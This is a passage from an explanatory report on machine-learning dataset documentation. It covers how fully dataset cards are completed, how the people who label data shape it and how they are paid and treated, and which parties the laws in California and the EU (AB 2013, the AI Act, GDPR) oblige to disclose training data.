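Much dataset documentation is left blank when nobody requires it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card, the platform's standard documentation page, though these datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

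*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that about two thirds of Hugging Face dataset cards described the dataset and its structure, but only 18% identified the source of the data and 12% had information about the annotators. These figures are out of date, since the platform has grown to more than 500,000 public datasets.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 58% discussed social concerns and 65% discussed the limits of generalising from the data, compared with 12% and 8% of papers in journals devoted to describing scientific data. One reason may be that NeurIPS encouraged authors to attach documentation. Machine-learning datasets may also raise social concerns more often than other scientific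 data does.

NeurIPS has since tightened its rules. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes the change from encouragement in 2021 to structured metadata and a formal checklist in 2025, and criticises the rules for still emphasising description. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), 426 of the 497 dataset papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 had a Croissant file that others could retrieve. Of the other 71, 69 gave no public address for the data, so almost all the papers with published data supplied the file. For 2026, NeurIPS also requires the responsible-AI metadata.

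A file can still leave many fields blank. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers, mostly about popular datasets, and found that the papers documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 Croissant fields. They relied on a language model to read 500 of the papers. More than 90% of the papers covered uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period, a basic part of provenance.

Even in medicine, where labelling mistakes can harm patients, widely used datasets can lack basic records of how they were labelled. In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) scored four widely used public collections of medical images on whether they recorded five facts about their labels: who made them, the labellers' credentials, the tool used, the date, and whether anyone had checked them. The average score was 0.4 out of 5. A set of chest CT scans scored highest, with 1, and two collections scored 0.

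This result is less damning than it sounds. It covers only the labels, not where the images came from. The scorers were promoting their own standard, and they gave half credit for information that was available but not in a form software could read. CheXpert, one of the collections that scored zero, is a set of chest X-rays whose labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so questions about who the annotator was don't fit it well. It also has a datasheet of 206 sentences, the longest of the ten that Peng and colleagues read. The low scores mainly show that nobody can trace individual labels automatically, which is a problem for an auditor with thousands of scans to check.

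Muthu and Shalen also converted 100 of the CT scans to their own standard, and the converted set passed all 21 automatic checks. But the original project had kept its radiologists anonymous, so the annotator entry describes a panel of board-certified radiologists, four to a scan, without identifying them. As Muthu and Shalen acknowledge, the checks require people to document a dataset's quality but don't ensure that the quality is good.

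### Writing by hand and by machine

Users created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, and people seem unlikely to document them all by hand. Gebru and colleagues nevertheless opposed automating datasheets. They wanted the questions to make a dataset's creators think, and a team that answers the questions itself can change its plans in response.

There is some evidence that documenting a dataset by hand prompts a team to reflect on its choices. A Google team building a dataset of biographies for translation work spent about 20 hours on its Data Card. Answering the card's questions led the team to reconsider how it had selected the data and to agree on what it meant by gender. This delayed the project, but Pushkarna and colleagues thought the process improved the dataset. They were describing their own method, though, and they also saw people fill in cards by hand without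 much reflection. Teams copied cards from similar datasets, errors included, and answered "N/A" when they were unsure.

Automatic tools are useful but still miss a good deal. Arda and colleagues asked language models to fill in the Croissant fields from the text of dataset papers. On 88 papers with human-checked answers, the best system scored 0.709 out of 1. The score combines fixed rules for the short fields with another model's graded judgements of the long ones, so it is not simply the share of correct answers. The system scored 0.752 on basic facts and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields. Newer models may do better, but dividing the work among several steps or agents lowered the scores.

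The kind of mistake matters too. When human annotators reviewed an earlier model's answers, 43% of the faults they found were incomplete answers, about 20% were answers in the wrong field, and about 10% were inventions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found similar omissions. Other models rated the quality of their best system's data cards 4.30 out of 5, but the system filled in only about 70% of the fields that it should have. Coverage across all systems was weak on ethics and maintenance, topics on which papers contain little information. Zhang and colleagues advise treating the cards as drafts for people to check.

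Invented claims are less common than omissions, but they can do more harm when they concern intentions. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that, of 48 model cards written by a language model, eight contained invented material about the motivation for the training data. A dataset's card also has to explain its makers' motives.

For the speech dataset, software could count the speakers over 65 at least as reliably as a person, and would arrive at 2.1%. It could report the 5% the team had wanted only if somebody had written that figure down. If nobody had, the field should stay empty, because a reader might mistake a fluent guess for a commitment.

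Pushkarna and colleagues similarly found that people who work with Data Cards liked automatic tables and statistics but objected strongly to automating fields that contain assumptions or reasons. This distinction seems right. Gebru and colleagues' argument for writing by hand is persuasive for intentions and decisions, where only the team knows the answer and writing it down may change the plan. The argument is much weaker for file counts and age distributions, and a team that leaves those to software has more time for the rest. A model could also draft the other fields from the team's records, provided that a named owner checks the draft, signs it and can answer questions about it.

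## What should be reported about the people who label data?

Many datasets contain raw material and people's judgements about it, such as whether a comment is abusive or a scan shows a tumour. A developer who trains a model on these judgements needs to know who the labellers were and what instructions they had. The labellers' pay and treatment also matter, even if every label is correct, and a labour authority may want to know about them.

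### How labellers shape a dataset

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) objects to the assumption that labellers are interchangeable. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, are mostly women in the United States and mostly men in much of the rest of the world. A team that starts recruiting in another country may therefore unintentionally change the ratio of women to men among its labellers. This could alter the labels in a dataset about online harassment, since women who have experienced abuse online are more likely than men to identify it as abuse.

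Training does not necessarily remove such differences. In a study described by Díaz and colleagues, Patton and colleagues had two groups label Twitter images for signs of coming violence among young people involved in Chicago gangs. One group was Chicagoans with ties to the community, and the other was graduate students of social work whom the researchers had trained for the task. The two groups' labels differed significantly. The Chicagoans knew the local slang and the gangs' activity, which the students did not, though the difference alone doesn't prove the Chicagoans right. Formal expertise can also mislead. In another study, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to report that a text stated a medical relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was real.

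The instructions matter too, partly because labellers tend to assume that the client knows best and try to guess what it wants. Díaz and colleagues give an invented example in which a team wants 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. Its members try 50 ratings each, test several wordings on small groups, and keep the one that causes the least confusion. They recruit people who have experienced online harassment, then exclude anyone who fails to mark certain tweets as toxic. This is a reasonable way to keep out people who take part in hateful communities, but it means that the remaining labellers agreed with the team from the start. Anyone who takes their later agreement as evidence of quality needs to know about that filter.

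Curators often settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. If three of five labellers call a comment harmless and two call it abusive, the dataset records it as harmless, just as it would after a vote of five to none. The two may have been the only labellers from the group that the comment insults. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* that curators of image datasets often discard pictures on which labellers disagree, which may remove people of mixed ethnicity from the data. Publishing the split of the votes would let later users decide such cases for themselves.

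### Questions for curators and for companies

CrowdWorkSheets is a form with 25 questions about a single dataset, ranging from the wording of the task to maintenance after release. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, wrote its *Transparency Template* (2024) for companies that buy labelling, often through vendors. The 2024 version is a draft with five questions for each project team and eight for the company as a whole, most with several parts. Partnership on AI has since released a final version, announced in *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain*. The table compares the 2024 draft with CrowdWorkSheets.

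| Subject | CrowdWorkSheets | Transparency Template |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which perspectives did the curator seek or screen out? What are the group statistics? | What skills did the task need? Where do workers live, and how many are employees, contractors or platform workers? |
| Instructions | What was the exact wording, and how did the curator check that it was clear? | Does the team test its instructions and give examples of right and wrong answers? |
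| Pay | How much, and by what standard? | By the task or by the hour? Above a living wage? For all completed work? |
| Disturbing material | What were the risks, and did labellers know of them beforehand? | What counts as traumatising, what support is there, and why does the company need this work? |
| Complaints | How could labellers reach the curator, and did this affect the labels? | How can workers contest rejected work or appeal against a suspension? |
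| Labellers' own data | Can they withdraw it later? | What does the company collect, and how does it protect it? |

The template leaves out disagreement between labellers, so a developer choosing a dataset would learn little about the labels from it. CrowdWorkSheets would be of limited use to a labour authority because it has only one question on pay and none on rejected work. A company could reasonably answer both. It should also break down its pay figures by project or country, because a company-wide average can hide one badly paid project.

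### Pay and distress

Even an accurate hourly rate can overstate what workers earn if it leaves out unpaid time. For every paid hour, crowdworkers in one survey that Díaz and colleagues cite spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly on looking for tasks. At that rate, someone paid $10 for an hour of tasks earns about $7.70 per hour worked. Another study found that counting unpaid work lowered the median wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. These figures are several years old and do not describe a vendor's salaried staff, but they show why Partnership on AI asks whether the rate covers training and reading the instructions. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) set the minimum at a living wage for the place where the worker lives.

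An account of the labeling should also include the share of work the client rejected and whether any of it ended up in the dataset. In one survey, 94% of crowdworkers had done work that was rejected or unpaid, often because the instructions were unclear. Some platforms let clients keep work they reject.

A labeller can agree to read disturbing material only if someone describes it beforehand. *AB 2653* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises *TIME* magazine's reporting on a project in Kenya. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to an outsourcing firm there, some of them describing child sexual abuse, torture and murder in detail. Workers labelled the passages to train a detector to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and one told *TIME* that he had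 recurring visions of what he had read. The project's good purpose doesn't justify the pay or excuse a lack of support. The public learned of these conditions because workers talked to a journalist.

### Who should write the report?

Of the four grounds for a duty to report (knowledge, decision, profit and ease), only knowledge applies to labellers. They know at first hand whether the instructions made sense and how long the work took. But they are the weakest party. Many have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss what they see, even to get emotional support. Amazon has reportedly suspended Mechanical Turk accounts for criticising the company, and clients can block workers who offer them feedback. Labellers also see only their own tasks, so they can't report how the curator combined the answers.

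The vendor knows about wages, hours and contracts. Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) lists questions for a developer to ask, such as how the vendor sets its rates and whether it has timed the task, including the time spent reading instructions. Some vendors will not know the answers because they use subcontractors or crowdsourcing platforms. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes these supply chains as fragmented and opaque, with much informal employment. Vendors should therefore be required to find out what their subcontractors pay.

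The developer, or a curator who commissions the labels, writes the guidelines and decides how to combine several answers into one label. It also chooses the vendor and agrees the price, which limits what the vendor can pay workers. It should therefore publish the account of how the labels were made, and the vendor should supply and sign the part on pay and conditions. A developer that cannot vouch for a vendor's payroll can at least make outside inspection a condition of the contract. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, gave the labelling vendor Appen 4 points out of 10. Fairwork reports that Appen's management made 15 changes after working with it, including more mental health support for content moderators and a better appeals process. Fairwork is describing its own influence, but the case suggests that a vendor can open itself to inspection and survive a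 poor score.

Labellers should be protected when they choose to speak, but they should have no duty to publish anything. Under such a duty, they could be punished for staying silent when speaking could get them fired. Secrecy clauses can reasonably stop a labeller from repeating a user's private messages, but they should not cover pay, working conditions or reports of suspected crimes to the authorities. Andrews and colleagues recommend anonymous feedback forms as some protection from retaliation. An employer can still expect a labeller who finds a passport in the data to flag it, provided there is a simple way to do so in paid time.

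This protection also helps keep developers honest. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can check whether a developer reported labellers' pay accurately by questioning its model. Checks may have to start with a complaint from a worker or vendor, and workers can complain about a false report only if they have seen it. Partnership on AI (2026) therefore wants workers to receive disclosures and take part in making them, as well as being one of their topics.

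### Describing a group without exposing a person

Andrews and colleagues want curators to record and report labellers' pronouns, age and ancestry. Few datasets of images of people include these details about their labellers. Díaz and colleagues warn that such details can make labellers identifiable.

Suppose a curator hires 60 people at an office in Nairobi to rate comments for religious insults, and three of them are Muslim. Developers ought to know this, since the ratings will hardly reflect Muslim opinion. But if the curator publishes each labeller's religion, sex and age beside their ratings, even without names, colleagues can pick out the only Muslim woman over 50 and see how she rated every comment.

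The usual remedy is to report totals for groups. Andrews and colleagues recommend this for sensitive facts about people in photographs, such as disability, and it suits labellers too. The curator can give religion, sex and age in separate tables so that nobody can combine them. But an average for a small group can still reveal individual ratings. If three of 60 labellers are Muslim and their average for a comment is the highest possible score, readers know how each of them rated it. The curator could set a minimum group size of ten for publishing ratings and state only that fewer than ten of the 60 were Muslim. The curator would also have to withhold the average for the other 57, because readers could combine it with the overall average to work out the Muslim labellers' average.

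Little information is lost if a dataset's curator doesn't report the answers of three Muslim labellers separately, because three people are poor evidence of what Muslims in general think. If Muslims' opinions matter to the dataset, the curator should recruit more Muslim labellers, which would also make each one harder to identify. An auditor who needs the individual records can examine them in confidence.

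### Crowdsourcing and incomplete data cards

Crowdsourced datasets tend to have less complete documentation. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,481 data cards from Hugging Face, 1,389 of which were tagged as having crowdsourced labels. A language model sorted each card's text into standard fields and gave each field a confidence level. A card's completeness was the average score of its fields, with empty fields scoring zero and filled ones scoring between 0.25 and 1 depending on the confidence level. The rank correlation between the tag and completeness was -0.384, on a scale from -1 to 1. This was the strongest correlation they reported for data cards, though the tag accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking.

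Zhang and colleagues suggest that crowdsourced projects are hard to coordinate and lack central oversight, but they did not test this explanation. Crowdsourced datasets might also be older or come from teams with less money, and a simple correlation cannot separate these causes. The figure also doesn't measure whether the labels are good or the cards are accurate. Because it covers the whole card, it doesn't establish that crowdsourced datasets have less information about their labellers.

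### Experts and models as labellers

Developers increasingly pay specialists such as programmers and doctors to write the answers that a model learns from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions Turing and Mercor as companies entering the business of human-made data. Because the experts' own words become training data, a dataset's documentation should include their qualifications as well as the instructions they received. It should also state whether they were allowed to use a chatbot, since a chatbot may have produced answers described as "written by experts". Experts' privacy is harder to protect, because a project may have only one heart surgeon, whom readers could identify from these details.

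Models also label data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, rated the data cards for Zhang and colleagues, who published the model's name and settings and had six graduate students annotate a sample of 1,200 model and data cards. The students agreed closely with one another, but they could consult the model's drafts, which may have made their answers more alike. A curator who uses a model as a labeller should report the model and the prompts, as any curator of model outputs should, and also how many labels people checked and whether they saw the model's answer first. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is weak evidence that a label is right, because the runs are not independent. Disclosures about wages and counselling don't apply to a model, but people may have rated the answers it was trained on, and its developer should report on those people's work.

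Wan and colleagues ask developers about the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to workers, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections. They also ask about the sources and purpose of synthetic data. The 13 companies they scored averaged about 41 out of 100 across all topics, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. In the 2024 index, several companies stated that they used no human labour to create training data. This can be true of a company that trains on another model's answers, even if thousands of people helped to train that model.

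Shen and colleagues argue that AI transparency laws should require details of data-labelling work, which existing laws do not. A Californian bill, AB 2653, would have gone further for AI products that the state buys. An early version would have required contractors to pay data workers a living wage and keep their workplaces free from psychological harm, according to CalMatters. The privacy committee amended the bill to require only a study of labour practices by the end of 2027. The amended bill stalled in committee on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2653* (2026).

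## Whom does the law oblige to disclose, and what?

California and the European Union both now require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires them to publish what their labellers earn. Since 2018, European data protection law has also required organisations that hold people's data to tell those people about it. These duties fall on whoever trains a model or decides how to use personal data. A party that only archives, curates or hosts a dataset has far fewer duties, even if it knows the most about the dataset.

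### California: twelve topics on a web page

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, covers generative AI: systems that produce text, images, video or audio resembling their training data. Since 1 January 2026, a developer has had to post documentation of its training data on its website before making such a system available to Californians, whether or not it charges for it. The duty reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022, and it arises again with each substantial modification. The documentation must cover at least these topics:

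1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of label used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
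7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning facts about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation (saying why is optional)

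A yes or no seems to be enough for the topics of copyright, licences, personal information, consumer information and synthetic data. For data scraped from the web, the true answer about copyright and personal information is nearly always yes, so a photographer could guess it without the disclosure. Most of the other topics concern provenance. Developers must also explain how the data furthers the system's purpose, which is close to stating the data's intended properties, but they can write this explanation after collecting the data. None of the topics covers known problems, so a developer that had counted the passports in its images could comply by stating only that the images include personal information.

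The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft in national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal entity. It also doesn't cover systems that are not for the public, such as a tool that only a hospital's medical staff use. It has no exemption for small firms, researchers or open models.

Lawyers differ on who counts as a developer. According to Mintz's *California’s GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* (2026), the duty extends to organisations that are "simply using GenAI models". Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) describes it as covering companies that substantially modify or fine-tune models. The statute supports the second account. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially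 modifies" an AI system or service for public use, and it counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works or performs. The definition does not require the original model to be the developer's own.

Suppose a travel company fine-tunes somebody else's model on 40,000 customer emails and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The company is a developer and must document the emails. It probably doesn't have to document the original model's training data, because the duty covers data "used by the developer" to train the system.

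A company is not a developer merely because it rents a chatbot and uses it unchanged. But the definition of a developer also covers anyone who designs a "service", and the statute counts testing as training. A company that built its own service around a rented model and tested it on 500 sample questions might therefore have to document those questions. Mintz's reading may be partly right for this reason, but the obligation would not extend to every user.

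AB 2013 sets no penalty and assigns no agency to read the documentation. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, a legislative committee's analysis expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. Frankfurt Kurnit, another firm, notes that both public and private parties can sue under that law. The attorney general and certain other public lawyers can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and can then seek an injunction or their money back, but not damages. A photographer, for example, would struggle to show that vague documentation had cost her anything. Enforcement of AB 2013 therefore falls mainly to public prosecutors, who have many other duties. AB 2013 remains in force despite a constitutional challenge by the developer xAI.

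### The European public summary

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 53(1)(d) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary. The template covers all stages of training and applies to free and open-source models too.

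| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its name, the model's name, the date of release in the EU, and any earlier model that this one modifies |
| Size and content | For each kind of data, one of three broad size ranges; types of content; languages; latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the others |
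| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if these are already public; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; collection period; types of site; a list of top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on people's use of the model or of its other products, and which products |
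| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, with some information about any that are not on the market |
| Other sources | A description, for instance of data that people labelled for the developer |
| Refusals of data mining | How it respected rights holders' refusals, and whether it has signed the EU's code of practice |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such content |

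The size ranges are very wide. For text, a developer chooses among less than a billion tokens (words or fragments of words), one billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. It doesn't have to reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

The list of domains is the most specific part. The developer ranks domain names, such as example.com, by the amount of content it scraped from each, and lists the top 10%. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If each had scraped 500,000 domains, the large firm would have to list 50,000 and the small one only 1,000. Both lists would probably include a national newspaper but not the personal website where the job-seeker put her CV. When rights holders ask whether their content was scraped from an unlisted domain, the Commission recommends that developers answer but does not require it.

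The list also covers only what the developer scraped or had someone else scrape for it. The template treats snapshots of Common Crawl as public datasets, so a developer that got all its web data from them could name and link to the archive without listing any domains, even though the archive contains the same websites. It is less clear how to report CommonPool, since each developer fetches the images itself.

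Even among public datasets, a developer must name only the large ones, which the template defines as those exceeding 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the developer trained on. If its public text datasets totaled 10 trillion tokens, it would not have to name any with 300 billion or fewer, such as English Wikipedia, which has several billion.

The Commission says it varies the detail by source to protect trade secrets. It asks for the least detail about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licence and already know about it. That reason is fair for a picture agency, but it doesn't apply to the people in the agency's pictures, who didn't sign the licence.

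A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model in the EU. If it later trains the model on data that changes the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027, and must state and justify any gaps where they can't recover the information without disproportionate effort. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments did not change these dates.

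So the European summary, unlike AB 2013, has a named forum with real penalties. But the AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, not which individual works it trained on. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that the summary is the only routine source of information for rights holders who want to know whether a developer respected their refusals. Kochetkov calls the duty procedural, suited more to a regulator's oversight than to people who might act on the information. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, judgments and policy documents, mostly European and American, and found none that created a general duty to acknowledge to authors that a developer had trained on their works.

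European law covers less fine-tuning than California's. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model usually becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The travel company with its 40,000 emails would fall far below that threshold. A company above it must name the original model and summarise only the data it added.

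### What regulators and customers receive

The developer of a general-purpose model must also keep fuller, non-public documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request under Article 53(1)(a). It must cover the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered it, the number of data points, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer must give companies that build the model into their own products a shorter version, covering the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curation. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that build on an open model may therefore have only the public summary.

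The Act's most demanding data rules concern high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applications. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. A company training such a program must consider where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. The company must also set out its assumptions about what the data measures, such as that past hiring decisions reflect ability. It must examine the data for biases and identify gaps that would prevent it from complying.

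This covers provenance, intended properties and known problems, including the duty to look for problems that was missing from CommonPool. Checking for bias can require sensitive personal data. For example, nobody can tell whether a program ranks Muslim applicants lower without knowing which applicants are Muslim. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the recent amendments extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

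Article 11 requires the company to write technical documentation before it sells the system. Under an annex to the Act, this must include, where relevant, "datasheets" that describe the datasets' provenance and main characteristics and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned the data. European law has therefore adopted at least the name of Gebru and colleagues' proposal. The documentation is for the authorities, who can also obtain access to the datasets. Article 13 entitles the deployer, here the employer, to instructions for use, including information about the datasets "when appropriate". Neither article entitles the applicant to any information about the data.

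Nobody has to comply with these articles yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amending law to 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on most high-risk systems were due to apply. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

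### Does Article 25(4) reach a dataset's supplier?

If the company with the ranking program bought its data, it needs the seller's help to explain where the data came from. Article 25(4) requires the developer of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for the system. The agreement must specify the information and assistance the developer needs to comply with the Act.

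Datasets are not on that list. Training data is arguably a component, since it goes into making the system, and the Act's preamble refers to suppliers whose products serve "model training". But a component could also be read as something inside the finished system, which a dataset is not. The drafting history doesn't settle the question. In a recital to its 2021 proposal, the Commission asked suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" to cooperate, but the final text omits the word "data". Legislators may have thought the new wording already covered data, or meant to leave it out.

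The broad reading seems better, because a developer could hardly comply with Article 10 if the one party that knew the data's origin could refuse to discuss it. A labelling company is an easier case, since labelling is a service. But the broad reading still leaves large gaps. The paragraph exempts third parties that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so if a dataset is a component, it places no duty on curators who release one on those terms. It also assumes that the developer has someone to make an agreement with, which isn't true if the team that released the dataset has dissolved. The main list of breaches for which the 2024 text sets fines does not include Article 25, so the main risk to a seller who declined to cooperate would be losing a customer.

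### Telling the people in the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not anyone trains a model. It binds the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller can be an archive, a curator, a developer or a deployer, if it operates in the EU or, in some cases, offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour.

Article 13 covers data that a controller collects directly from people, as when a chatbot company keeps its users' conversations. When collecting the data, the controller must tell them who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data, and what rights they have, including the right to complain to a regulator. If it later decides to use the conversations for another purpose, such as training, it must tell them beforehand.

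Article 14 applies when the controller did not collect the data from the people it describes, as is usually the case for web datasets. The controller owes them nearly the same information as if it had collected the data directly, plus the categories of data it holds and the source, including whether the source was public. It must normally tell them within a month. Read literally, the article would require a European curator who copied the job-seeker's CV to write to her within weeks. She would then learn about the dataset before anyone had trained on it, which no other rule described here would ensure.

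In practice she is unlikely to be notified directly. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it mentions scientific research in particular. The preamble lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place as factors to consider. A curator with billions of images and no addresses for most of the people in them has a strong case for the exemption. The controller must then protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public.

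The exception has limits. In 2019 Poland's data protection authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000 for relying on a website notice to inform most of the more than six million people whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode had emailed the 90,000 or so whose email addresses it had, but had not posted letters to the rest because of the cost. A Warsaw court later overturned part of the decision but agreed that Bisnode had to inform people who were still in business. The emails let people object to Bisnode's use of their data, and more than 12,000 did.

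Bisnode had postal addresses for people it didn't write to, whereas a curator of web images usually has only a face and perhaps a name in the caption. But a CV normally includes an email address, and Hong and colleagues found legible CVs with ordinary software, so a curator who looked for CVs could write to their owners. A curator who never looked can say that it doesn't know whom to tell, and the GDPR does not generally require a controller to identify people just so that it can comply. For most people in a web dataset, a page on a website they have no reason to visit replaces individual notice. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

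### What the proposals would add

Several proposals would let rights holders find out whether a developer trained on a particular work. The most detailed, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would have created a right to this kind of check, called a membership query. The rights holder would send the developer proof of identity and the registration numbers of one or more works. Within 30 days, the developer would have to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies, using methods that would recognise a picture even after cropping or resizing, and send back a list of what it found.

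Each further day without an answer would count as a separate violation, for which the developer would owe $1,000 or the actual damages, whichever was greater. A developer that ignored a request for 100 days could owe $70,000. But the rights holder would have to give 30 days' notice before suing, so a developer could ignore the request until the notice arrived and then cure the violation by answering within the 30 days, without owing anything.

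The bill covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings, so the job-seeker could not have asked about her CV. It also exempted models trained only on free public datasets, presumably because rights holders could search those themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the bill's sponsors and the trade association TechNet among its opponents, some of whom called it impossible to obey. According to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 12–0 in June 2026. The Appropriations Committee then held it on 13 August. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

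The European Parliament went further in a 2026 resolution, which called for developers to list each copyrighted work they had trained on. That would close the gap left by the list of top domains. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the law needed to require this. A new template would not be enough, because the Commission has taken the view that naming individual works goes beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires.

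US Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has taken several forms. In December 2025, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised a right to sue companies that trained on a person's data without explicit consent. The National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) adds that developers would have to publish a detailed "Training Data Use Record" and a similar record of the data used when the model runs. The training record may since have been dropped, as the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, which appears to describe a later draft, doesn't mention it. Copyright holders could instead get a subpoena after swearing to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on their work. Unlike a published record, which anyone could read, a subpoena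 would be available only to those who already suspect a particular model.

The subpoena resembles one in a separate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act. A developer that refused to comply would be presumed to have copied the work unless it showed otherwise. Senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. The CLEAR Act would require developers to report their use of copyrighted works even if no rights holder asked, and copyright owners could sue developers that failed to report, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026).

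None of these federal bills has become law. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, still listed Blackburn's act as a discussion draft in late November. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The White House wants Congress to let the courts decide whether training infringes copyright. That position doesn't rule out a disclosure law, but it makes Blackburn's version less likely to pass in full.

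### Who is left out

Even if all these proposals passed, the new duties would fall on developers. The table shows how enacted laws apply to each party. "As controller" means that the GDPR's notice duty applies if the party is a controller subject to the GDPR. Apart from that duty, no disclosure rule names website owners, archives, curators or hosts, and no disclosure rule at all names labellers.

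| Party | AB 2013 | AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Act: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | GDPR notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Not named | Not named | Not named | As controller |
| Archive | Not named | Not named | Not named | As controller |
| Curator of a free dataset | Not named | Not named | Not named | As controller |
| Seller of a dataset | Not named | Not named | Perhaps, by agreement with the developer | As controller |
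| Labelling company | Not named | Not named | Probably, by agreement with the developer | Usually its client's duty |
| Labeller | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Host | Not named | Not named | Not named | As controller |
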